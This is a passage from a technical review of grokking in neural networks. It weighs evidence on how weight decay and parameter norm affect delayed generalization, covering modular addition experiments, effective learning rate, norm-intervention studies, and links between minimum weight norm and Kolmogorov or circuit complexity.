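In the two-circuit model, λ cancels out of the comparison between the circuits, so the critical dataset size should not depend on it. When Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiments with several values of λ, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided, consistent with this prediction. The same was true for most of the other tasks.

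Nanda and colleagues' results on a smaller table (P = 53) are harder to reconcile with this. Their networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggested that a smaller table takes less norm to memorize, so only stronger decay favors the rule. That can't be right if λ cancels. More likely, λ affects whether a network starting from random parameters reaches the better solution in the time allowed. The ungrokking networks avoided this problem because they started with the rule.

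A larger sweep, reported in Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), gives similar evidence. Kataria trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Nearly all the networks generalized within 150,000 steps at λ = 1 and above, but fewer than 60 percent did at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical λ, memorization is stable however long training lasts. Runs of 150,000 steps can't establish this, since some of the networks Varma and colleagues trained generalized only after millions of steps.

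Very strong decay causes a different failure. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, report that both too little and too much decay prevent generalization on addition modulo 97. In one comparison, none of five four-layer networks with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, generalized at λ = 0.002, while all five did at λ = 0.0005. The two groups also differed in learning rate and width, so decay may not be the only cause. Manir and Rupa think the stronger decay kept the networks from fitting even the training data. Their explanation is compatible with the two-circuit model, in which raising λ reduces the total logit and so weakens both circuits.

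### Large initial weights and other kinds of data

*Omnigrok* relates generalization to the norm of the whole network, without identifying its circuits. Liu and colleagues fixed the norm at several values and minimized training loss at each by changing only the direction of the parameter vector. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, because it is high when the norm is too small to fit the data and stays near zero beyond a certain norm. Test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a much larger norm than this can fit its training data without generalizing, then generalize once weight decay has reduced its norm.

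If only decay acts on the norm after the network has fit its data, the norm falls as e^(−λt), where t is again the number of steps times the learning rate. Going from a starting norm N₀ to a norm N₁ at which the network generalizes then takes

t = ln(N₀/N₁)/λ.

Liu and colleagues tested this on networks that learned to imitate another small network. They doubled the size of the usual starting weights and varied λ from 0.03 to 1. The time to fit the training data didn't depend on λ, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. Networks whose starting weights were half the usual size generalized quickly at every λ.

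They then produced grokking on ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights and training on less data. They used only 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST's training set, and test accuracy improved long after the network had fit its training data. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative showed a weaker delay with starting weights six times their usual size. A network that predicted a property of molecules started with weights three times their usual size and showed a sharp, delayed drop in test loss. It had no weight decay, so something else must have caused the improvement.

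In addition modulo P, grokking happens even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that an orderly representation of the numbers works at a lower norm because the network has only about P cases to classify, instead of on the order of P² when it represents the numbers as unrelated symbols. Ordinary starting weights are then too large for the orderly representation. This resembles the efficiency argument, but it is based on the number of cases to classify instead of on logits. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value throughout training on an algorithmic task, the delay before generalization almost vanished.

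The formula for the delay is too simple for modular addition. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, decay alone would have halved the norm in about 700 steps, but generalization took around 10,000. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits up while decay pushes them down, so the norm falls more slowly than it would under decay alone. Kataria also found that the delay depends less strongly on λ than the formula predicts. The number of steps to generalization fell roughly as λ^(−0.64).

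Kataria compared the norm at memorization with the norm at generalization in fourteen networks that had a clear delay between the two. The norm was lower at generalization in all fourteen, with a median ratio of 0.42. This comparison doesn't measure efficiency directly, because the networks may have different logits at the two points. A network that has just memorized its data may also have a larger norm than memorization needs. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm fell between steps 200 and 1,500 while the logits from both the memorizing and generalizing circuits were still rising. So at least part of the decline in norm can come from existing circuits becoming more efficient, before the rule replaces memorization.

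### The maximum-margin network for modular addition

The efficiency argument explains why weight decay might favor a rule over a memorized table, but many different circuits can compute the same rule. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which circuit has the largest margin for its norm, because very weak weight decay favors that circuit if training finds the best solution.

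They studied a network with one hidden layer whose activation function is x². A hidden unit adds a weight u_a for the first number to a weight v_b for the second, squares the sum, and passes the result to the outputs. They proved that if the network has at least 4(P − 1) hidden units and trains on the whole addition table, then in every maximum-margin solution each active hidden unit uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

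The square supplies the multiplication that the trigonometric identities need. If u_a = cos(wa) and v_b = cos(wb), then (u_a + v_b)² contains

2cos(wa)cos(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)).

Units with the same frequency but shifted angles can cancel the unwanted terms and leave the score for a + b. Other networks fit the whole table without this structure, but with smaller margins.

More frequencies help by widening the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. For P = 113 and cosines with a total weight of 1, a single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015, because the closest wrong answer scores almost as high as the correct one. With equal weights, the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found give a margin of 0.48, and all 56 distinct frequencies give 1.01, because every wrong answer then gets the same low score.

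Trained networks partly match the theorem. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 71 with the ordinary squared-norm penalty, and each hidden unit they show uses mainly one frequency. When they trained a network with the x² activation under the norm their theorem assumes, its margin approached the predicted maximum. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied on addition modulo 113 used the same kind of waves, but in the main set of runs they used only three to five of the 56 frequencies.

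One possible reason is the choice of norm. The theorem's norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors. A unit's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so spreading the output over more units doesn't increase this norm. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared norm, which rises by a factor of only about 1.6 when a unit's output doubles, so concentrating the output in fewer units lowers the penalty. In a rough calculation for the x² network, assuming equal weights and the same number of units for every frequency, those five frequencies reach a given margin with about 27 percent less squared norm than all 56. A transformer has a different architecture, so this may not be why it uses so few frequencies, but using few of them doesn't show that training failed to find a low-norm solution.

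The theorem also assumes that the network trains on the whole table, so it can't show why a network generalizes from part of it. It explains why weak decay favors networks built from waves over other networks that add correctly. The claim that such a network beats memorization on partial data rests on the efficiency measurements and the ungrokking experiments.

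## The view that falling norm is not what produces generalization

In most experiments on modular addition, the norm falls as the network generalizes. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that this does not show which causes the other. A smaller norm may help the network find a better solution, or finding a better solution may let weight decay reduce the norm without harming accuracy.

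The dispute conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that a network can't grok without weight decay, that decay sets how long generalization is delayed, and that decay determines which solution the network reaches. Something that only speeds up training could make a network generalize sooner without changing what it learns.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is not always necessary for generalization, since Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues offered an explanation for such cases in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial regression task using plain gradient descent without regularization, and its training loss still fell long before its test loss.

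Their explanation depends on how much a network's features change during training. A feature is the response of a hidden unit to the input. In lazy training, the features stay nearly fixed, and the network fits the data by recombining them, much as a linear model would. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

The scale of a network's output can determine how much its features change during training. Take a network with one hidden unit and output α(uv − 1)x, where u produces the feature ux, v reads it out, and α is a fixed multiplier. Training starts at u = v = 1, where the output is zero, and the target is x, so uv must rise to 1 + 1/α. Both weights grow to about 1.41 when α = 1, but only to about 1.005 when α = 100, which leaves the feature almost unchanged.

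Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and the training set is large enough to reveal the rule but not so large that test loss falls along with training loss. The network first fits the data with its poor features. Training on the small remaining error then slowly improves the features, and test loss falls late. The norm has no direct role in this account, but large starting weights can also make training lazy, so Liu and colleagues' experiments with enlarged starting weights fit both explanations.

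This doesn't contradict the two-timescale theorem, which describes training after the training error has nearly vanished. In regression, the gradient vanishes with the error, so without weight decay a network trained by gradient flow stops changing at that point. Kumar and colleagues' network improves before its training error gets that low.

Classifiers are different because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Lyu and Li showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) that once a homogeneous network fits its data closely enough, training without decay keeps increasing a smoothed version of its margin relative to its norm. The loss therefore has some of the same effect as weak decay, even while the norm grows.

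For this reason, a rising norm is weaker evidence against the norm account than it seems. Suppose the norm of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms rises from 10 to 20 while its margin rises from 5 to 50. The network's output grows with the square of its norm, so scaling the weights down to give a margin of 1 would leave a norm of 4.5 at the start and 2.8 at the end. The norm has doubled, but the norm required for a given margin has fallen by more than a third.

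However, the pressure from the loss is very weak. If a single weight m sets the margin and the loss is e^(−m), gradient flow gives dm/dt = e^(−m), so m grows only as the logarithm of time. Raising the margin from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. Adam shortens this time by rescaling small gradients, but then rounding error becomes a problem.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found that a rounding error in the softmax function prevents grokking in networks without regularization. A classifier normally uses softmax to turn its scores into probabilities, exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If there are two answers and the correct one leads by 17, the total is proportional to 1 + e^(−17), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer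 raises the correct answer's score.

Prieto and colleagues avoided it by replacing the exponential with a function that equals x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Scores of 17 and 0 then give odds of only 18 to 1, and networks grokked without weight decay. They also found that after a network has fit its data, the gradient mostly scales up the existing weights, which raises the network's confidence without changing its answers. When they removed the part of the gradient that points along the weights, networks generalized quickly. These experiments show that decay is not necessary, but the norm still matters on this account, because its growth causes the delay and decay helps by opposing that growth.

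Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and argue that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. They first trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a new network on arithmetic modulo 107, partly through distillation, in which it learned to imitate the first network's output probabilities. The new network generalized without weight decay, even though its norm rose throughout training. Distillation worked even with only 20 percent of the arithmetic table as training data, whereas networks trained on that much data without distillation had not generalized after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

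Using a teacher weakens the counterexample, because the teacher's outputs carry information that ordinary labels don't provide, from a network that has already learned a closely related rule. Without a teacher, the network trained on 30 percent of the table grokked within 15,000 iterations only with weight decay. Singh and colleagues also present the rising norm as evidence against circuit efficiency, but that theory is about the norm two circuits need to produce the same logits. It doesn't require the norm of the whole network to fall from its starting value.

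### Layers that ignore the scale of their weights

Another objection starts from batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers. It rescales each hidden unit's input to a fixed mean and variance across a batch of examples. Doubling the weights that feed the unit doubles both its input and the input's spread, so the normalized value stays the same. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), van Laarhoven pointed out that shrinking such weights therefore can't make the function simpler, because it doesn't change the function. These layers also have no minimum-norm solution, since halving the weights always leaves the function the same.

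Decay still affects how the layer trains. Write its weights as w = rv, where r is their norm and v is a vector of length 1 that gives their direction. Since L(rv) = L(v) for every positive r, the chain rule gives ∇L(rv) = ∇L(v)/r. A step of gradient descent is therefore

rv − η∇L(v)/r = r[v − (η/r²)∇L(v)].

The direction v moves as it would at norm 1 with a learning rate of η/r², which is called the effective learning rate. Halving the norm quadruples it. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is η/r, and halving the norm doubles it.

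Without decay, the effective learning rate falls by itself. Moving along w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem each step makes w longer. If G is the length of ∇L(v), a step adds η²G²/r² to the squared norm. Decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ),

and at that norm the length of a step relative to the weights is ηG/r² = √(2ηλ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about 0.01 radians, whatever the size of G. Quadrupling λ doubles the turn. In these layers, then, decay works as a control on the learning rate.

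In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied decay to different parts of image classifiers and found that most of the improvement in test accuracy came from the layers with batch normalization. Decay can't simplify the function in those layers, so the improvement had to come from its effect on training. They also identified other mechanisms that depend on the optimizer and architecture, so the effective learning rate doesn't explain every benefit of decay.

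### Holding the norm fixed

Lyle and colleagues asked whether the effective learning rate also explains grokking. They trained a transformer with a single attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20 percent of the pairs, for a million steps. The network had no normalization layers, so its weights affected the scale of its outputs. In some runs they let the parameter norm change, and in others they periodically rescaled the parameters to their original norm.

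Runs with a roughly constant norm generalized quickly and consistently across random starting points, while runs whose norm was free to change needed strong decay to do so. In those runs, the learning rate had a larger effect than the weight-decay coefficient. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the effective learning rate, not the norm by itself, is responsible for grokking.

The experiment shows that the norm needn't fall below its starting value. It is less convincing about the effective learning rate, because rescaling also stops the norm from growing during memorization. Liu and colleagues had already found that holding the norm small nearly removes the delay, and they took this as support for the norm account. The comparison between learning rate and decay is also hard to interpret, because decoupled decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, so a higher learning rate also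 makes them shrink faster.

With the addition of layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations separately for each input, the networks with a fixed norm no longer generalized at all. Lyle and colleagues explain that normalization made the inputs to attention unusually large, so attention concentrated too sharply and became hard to train. A network with a free norm could correct this by shrinking the matrices that control attention, but a network with a fixed norm could not. Generalization returned when they applied decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers. In this architecture, some parameters had to shrink, though the total norm was a poor guide to which ones.

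Lyle and colleagues then trained the repaired network at a learning rate too low for grokking and raised the rate later. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and produced generalization, even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. Since they held the weight norm fixed, this is better evidence that larger relative steps can trigger grokking. But decay was still active on the normalization scales, so the experiment doesn't show that larger steps would have been enough without it.

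### How decay affects the delay

The evidence that decay affects timing is much stronger than the evidence that it is necessary. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a law for the delay that resembles Liu and colleagues' formula but uses the measured rate at which the norm shrinks. If V is the squared norm, their law is

delay ≈ ln(V at memorization / V after grokking) / γ,

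where γ is the fraction by which V shrinks at each step.

They tested it on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the addition table. They trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and did ten runs at each value of λ.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grokking | V at memorization | V after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none within 15,000 | 14,686 | 11,877 |
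| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none | – | 232 |

The law predicts the delay fairly well between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. Decay alone multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it shrinks the squared norm by a fraction of about 2ηλ. The delay, multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio, should then be 500 steps. The measured value ranged from 625 at λ = 0.1 to 434 at λ = 1.0.

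Truong and colleagues concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking of the norm by 41 percent, because at λ = 1 they measured a γ of about 0.0014 and compared it with ηλ = 0.001. But γ describes the squared norm, for which decay alone would give 2ηλ = 0.002. The norm therefore fell more slowly than under decay alone, as expected if the loss keeps pushing the weights up.

The networks that failed to grok at λ = 0.01 might have done so with more training. If the delay grows in proportion to 1/λ, they would need more than 100,000 steps, and they were trained for at most 15,000. At λ = 2.0, the average norm was almost the same at memorization and after training, so a fall in norm can't explain why three runs eventually generalized. Strong decay probably made it difficult to fit the training data.

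Other tests also support the law only roughly. When Truong and colleagues raised the modulus from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. On sparse parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among a few relevant bits is even or odd, networks generalized at the same time as they fit the data or slightly earlier. Their squared norm then rose by 64 to 97 percent by the end of training. The law predicts no delay in such cases, but these results also show that networks can generalize without a fall in norm even when decay is strong.

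Kataria's sweep shows that the time to generalization depends on more than weight decay. It fell roughly as the square root of the learning rate, and doubling the share of the table in the training set cut it to about a quarter. The norm at memorization was almost uncorrelated with the time to generalization, though networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. That comparison used only fourteen runs, so it is weak evidence against a law in which the starting norm matters.

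### Setting the norm by intervention

In all these measurements, the norm changed along with everything else in training. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), from the same group, controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Their main experiments used a small network without normalization, which learned addition modulo 59 from 40 percent of the addition table.

With λ = 1 and the norm left unconstrained, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 55. At a given λ, this value varied by only 1 to 2 percent across different amounts of training data, so it looks like a threshold. The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting points, but at some point after memorization they began rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

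| Held norm, relative to the norm at grokking in free training | Median steps at η = 0.001 | Median steps at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all of these norms, so the apparent threshold was not a real one. But the delay grew exponentially with the held norm between 0.85 and 1.25 times the reference value, and raising the norm by a tenth of the reference value slightly more than doubled the delay. At 1.30 times the reference value and the lower learning rate, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, though most did by 30,000. Stopping at 20,000 steps would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking.

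The intervention also removes nearly all of the ordinary effect of weight decay, because decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. These networks therefore generalized with no fall in norm and almost no influence from decay on the direction of their weights, although their norm was still limited. This strongly supports the critics' claim that the fall in norm isn't essential.

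However, this result counts against the effective learning rate as an explanation. Under Adam, going from the lowest held norm to the highest makes each step about 35 percent smaller relative to the weights. If only relative step size mattered, an eightfold increase in the learning rate should have changed the delay far more than this change in norm did. Instead, the change in norm multiplied the delay by 19, while the eightfold increase in learning rate cut it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

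A more likely reason is that the norm sets the scale of the outputs. The network multiplies three weight matrices, so increasing all three by 53 percent, the full range of the experiment, would multiply the outputs by roughly 3.6. A network with large weights is already very confident in its memorized answers, and its training is lazier in Kumar and colleagues' sense. If this is right, the norm account and the lazy-to-rich account describe much the same process here. Dividing the outputs by a constant while holding the norm fixed would test this.

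The pattern held for addition with four different moduli and for a small attention model without normalization. In the attention model, the delay rose about a hundredfold between relative norms of 0.85 and 1.15. With layer normalization, the pattern largely disappeared, and holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most a factor of two. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls timing only where it sets the scale of the function the network computes.

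The control experiments narrow the claim further. Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them changed the delay by no more than about 15 percent, because training soon restored the usual norm. Holding the norm below the reference value sped up grokking no more than stronger decay did. The only effect that no weight-decay setting could reproduce was the long delay from holding the norm high, and on sparse parity weaker decay reproduced that too.

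These results also undercut a theorem in the group's delay-law paper that a delay under weight decay is possible only if the norm falls. The proof assumes that any network with a larger norm than the final solution has a clearly higher test loss. Yet the networks with held norms reached at least 90 percent test accuracy at norms well above the usual one.

### Which solution training reaches

None of the timing experiments shows that weight decay determines which solution a network learns. They measure when networks reach high test accuracy on a task with one correct rule, so nearly every network that succeeds has learned to add. Truong and colleagues found that the wave-like features used for modular addition become stronger while the norm is falling, but they didn't manipulate those features or make any causal claim about them.

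The effective learning rate does not settle the question either. Larger relative steps move a network faster, but this does not explain why it would end at a general rule. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the networks with layer normalization, noting that a network can keep changing its features while moving from one poor solution to another.

The best evidence that weight decay affects which solution training reaches is ungrokking, in which Varma and colleagues' networks lost a general rule they had already learned. Changing the dataset size can change which solution needs less norm, and this can explain why the rule survives at one size and disappears at another. A change in training speed can't explain that. It has also been proved for linear regression that decay can change which solution training reaches, as it did in the two-parameter model.

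The contrast is less sharp for classifiers, because cross-entropy loss favors large margins relative to the norm with or without decay. Removing decay may mainly change how long the network takes to reach a similar solution. A classifier that groks without decay therefore shows that decay is not necessary, but it does not refute the claim that training favors solutions with a low norm for their margin. To test that claim, researchers need training data that several rules fit equally well.

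## The view that the lowest-norm network is the simplest one

One view is that when several rules fit the training data equally well, the lowest-norm network follows the rule with the shortest program. Weight decay would then be a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Simplicity here usually means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed programming language. A program that adds numbers of any size takes a few lines, but one that reproduces a random million-bit table usually has to be nearly as long as the table, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit tables.

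Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a link between K(f) and the representation cost of f, which is the smallest norm with which a given architecture can compute f. The November 2026 version of the paper proves it for looped transformers. These apply the same block of layers again and again, and their working memory grows by one position at each pass, so they can compute anything that a computer program can. Their weights have fixed precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. The theorem says that, over all such networks that compute f,

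min ‖w‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂K(f).

Here ‖w‖ₚᵖ is the sum of |wᵢ|ᵖ over all weights, for any fixed p ≥ 1. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For p = 2, the left side is the squared norm in units of δ². If K(f) is a million bits, the right side is about 50,000.

With fixed precision, the norm can work as a count of nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight has a size of at least δ, so it adds at least δᵖ to the sum, and the left side can't be smaller than the number of nonzero weights. The two are nearly equal if almost all nonzero weights have size δ, as in the networks that Musat constructs for very long programs. This is why the same formula holds for every p, although the choice of norm changes the solution in ordinary linear classifiers. The norm is no longer a count when weights are larger than δ. With δ = 0.25, one weight of 1 adds as much to the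 squared norm as sixteen weights of 0.25.

### From a network to a program and back

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Let N be the left side of the formula for some network that computes f, so the network has at most N nonzero weights. Units with no nonzero incoming weights contribute nothing, and deleting them leaves at most about N units. A description of the network lists the number of nonzero weights in each row of each weight matrix, then the column and value of each one. The row counts and values take a number of bits proportional to N. Each column is an address among up to N positions, so it takes log₂N bits. Together with a fixed program that simulates looped transformers, the list is a program for f of length N log₂N plus some multiple of N. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂K(f).

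The other half stores a program in a network. A weight that is either 0 or δ carries at most one bit in its value, but the positions of the nonzero weights can carry much more. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to place ten nonzero weights in a 100 × 100 matrix, so their positions can encode 111 bits, or about 11 per nonzero weight. As the program and the matrix grow, the number of bits per weight approaches the logarithm of the program's length, which matches the number of bits needed for each address in the first half.

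The rest of the network reads the pattern one entry per pass, using two pointers that move through the rows and columns of the matrix. It copies the entries into its working memory, where an interpreter, a fixed set of weights that imitates a universal computer, decodes and runs them as a program. The interpreter is the same size for every program, and the reading mechanism grows more slowly than the stored pattern, so for long enough programs the pattern accounts for nearly all of the norm.

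"Long enough" can be very long. For a program of a million bits, the proof uses a matrix with 2,518 rows and about 375,000 nonzero weights, over seven times the 50,000 in the formula. The reading mechanism needs about nine more weights of size 1 for each row. With δ = 0.1, these add roughly 22,700 to the squared norm, while the stored program adds only 3,750. The network would also make more than six million passes to read its program before it processed its input. A more efficient design may exist, but at this size, the construction doesn't make norm a good measure of program length.

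### Errors on new inputs

The first half of the proof also leads to a bound on errors. Draw n training examples at random from some source. With probability at least 1 − ε, every looped transformer that halts on all inputs and fits all n examples gives a wrong answer on a new input from that source with a probability below

(δ⁻ᵖ‖w‖ₚᵖ log₂‖w‖ₚᵖ + C‖w‖ₚᵖ − ln ε) / n,

where C is a constant. With δ = 1, a squared norm of 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the first term contributes about 10 percentage points.

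The reasoning is that a function with a 10 percent error rate has only a 0.003 percent chance of fitting 100 random examples. Relatively few functions have low-norm networks, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them fits a large training set by luck. The bound doesn't include the network's total size, so it can be small even for a network with far more parameters than training examples.

The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. If that source never produces some kind of input, errors on it don't affect the bound, and two networks that fit the training data perfectly and have the same norm can give opposite answers on it.

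The same argument works for any way of describing functions that one fixes before seeing the data, so the bound is not evidence that short programs are more likely to be true. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a low-norm perfect fit exists, since that depends on the true rule being simple, which is an assumption about the world. More generally, Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning algorithm relies on restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

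Sterkenburg writes about the ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which gives shorter programs a higher probability before seeing any data. In one version, the probability of f is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit of K(f) halves it. Musat proves that, with a suitable λ, the network that best balances training loss and norm compresses the data almost as well as the most probable function under this prior. The suitable λ depends on the length of the best possible compression, which is normally unknown, but a rough estimate is enough. The two functions have nearly equal total code lengths, but they can still disagree on unseen inputs.

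### Logic circuits and formulas

Ordinary networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so Musat's theorem doesn't apply to them. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot measures the simplicity of a function by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest logic circuit that approximates it to within an error ε. Unlike program length, this measure accounts for running time, since a short program that loops a million times may need an enormous circuit.

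Jacot's main result relates circuit size to a measure of a network's parameters. A simplified version of the measure is

R = Σ |wᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂wᵢ‖,

which weights the size of each parameter by how strongly the output depends on it. If R is small, one can randomly delete all but about (R/ε)² connections and change the output by only about ε, and a small logic circuit can imitate what remains. In the other direction, Jacot shows how to combine small circuits into a residual network with a low value of the full measure.

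Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimizing the measure might yield a circuit with a million gates where a thousand would do. The measure also penalizes abrupt changes in the output, so a network that closely approximates a step function has a high value of the measure, even though a tiny circuit can compute the function.

Musat describes this as a result about weight norm, but Jacot's measure, R, isn't the norm that weight decay shrinks. Jacot chose a weighted sum of absolute values to avoid problems with the squared norm in deep networks. Suppose three weights in a chain multiply to give an output of 8. Their squared norm is smallest, at 12, when each weight is 2. Doubling the output to 16 raises the smallest squared norm by only 59 percent, but it doubles R. One strong chain can therefore have a smaller squared norm than two weaker ones with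 the same total output, even when the difference has nothing to do with circuit size. Jacot has not shown that training minimizes either version of the measure, and leaves such a guarantee to future work.

The match between low norm and simplicity is exact in a much simpler case. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that correspond one-to-one with logical formulas. The inputs are bits, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit computes one clause, such as "x₁ and not x₂", and the output unit responds if any clause is true. The formula "(x₁ and not x₂) or x₃" needs two hidden units, with weights (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each nonzero first-layer weight stands for one appearance of a variable in the formula, so the squared norm of that layer is the formula's length. The smallest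 squared norm that can represent a given function is therefore the length of its shortest formula of this type, which is three in the example.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, tested weight decay on these networks with seven input bits. Ordinary gradient descent can't directly train weights with only three possible values, so the main experiments used a random sampler. It proposed small changes to the weights and accepted them with a probability that depended on the training error and, with decay, on the norm. One set of target functions was the parity of the first k bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. For k = 4, the sampler with decay found the shortest formula exactly and reached 100 percent test accuracy. Decay improved test accuracy for parities of up to four bits, but not for longer ones.

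Parity shows that "simplest" depends on the language used to describe a function. The shortest formula for k-bit parity contains k·2^(k−1) variables, counting repeats, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. A program for parity takes a few lines for any number of bits, since it only has to flip a bit whenever it reads a 1. For these networks, seven-bit parity is the most complex function, and more training data lowered test accuracy on it. The networks' lowest-norm solution is the simplest formula, which can be very different from the simplest program.

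In *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks*, Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto proved a looser correspondence for a broader class of networks, in which the size of a network is polynomially related to the size of the equivalent set of logical rules. Their result does not cover the network's norm.

### Whether training can find the simplest network

Program length depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most the length of an interpreter. This constant does not affect Musat's theorem, because it becomes negligible as K(f) grows, but it can easily change which of two particular rules counts as simpler. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, two rules with programs of 300 and 2,000 bits in one language could rank in the opposite order in another. The theorem also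 allows the norm to rank two functions in the wrong order if their complexities differ by a small percentage.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem describes only the global minimum of the norm and does not cover training. No training procedure can always find that minimum. If one could always find the lowest-norm looped transformer that produces a given string, the norm would provide an estimate of the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can compute such an estimate for all strings. Finding the smallest logic circuit is possible in principle, but Jacot notes that no known algorithm does much better than trying every possibility. Weight decay does not avoid these obstacles, and it can get stuck at a local minimum of the norm. It might still find simple solutions to the tasks that people actually train networks on, but that would need separate evidence.

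The assumptions about the network also exclude most current practice. A language model that writes out intermediate reasoning does run in a loop, since it reads its own output, and Musat expects the theorem to extend to most looped designs that can run any program. The fixed-precision assumption is harder to reconcile with ordinary training, because floating-point numbers aren't evenly spaced. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is below 10⁻³⁷. A nonzero weight can therefore add almost nothing to the norm, so the norm no longer reflects how many weights are nonzero.

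### The best solution and the typical solution

Even if the lowest-norm network were the simplest, a typical network with small weights might not be simple. Suppose one network computes function A with a penalty of 10, and a million networks compute function B with a penalty of 12 each. Minimizing the penalty selects A. But a random process that visits each network with probability proportional to e^(−penalty) visits networks that compute B about 135,000 times as often as the one that computes A. Anyone who infers a system's goals from simplicity would have to say which kind of selection training resembles.

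Musat studied whether random weights give looped transformers Solomonoff's preference for short programs, and his partial results are negative. He considered increasingly large networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a small-norm network goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, the nonzero weights become too sparse for the network to work, because producing output requires a unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the output. With a million weights, of which 100 are nonzero on average, his bound implies that at most 2 percent of networks ever produce output or halt. He leaves open whether random weights could still favor short programs when the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit.

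A prior that directly assigns each function a probability that falls exponentially with the smallest norm needed to compute it doesn't work either. The number of functions that networks can compute with a norm of N, in the theorem's units, grows roughly as 2^(N log₂N). This is faster than e^(−cN) shrinks for any constant c, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

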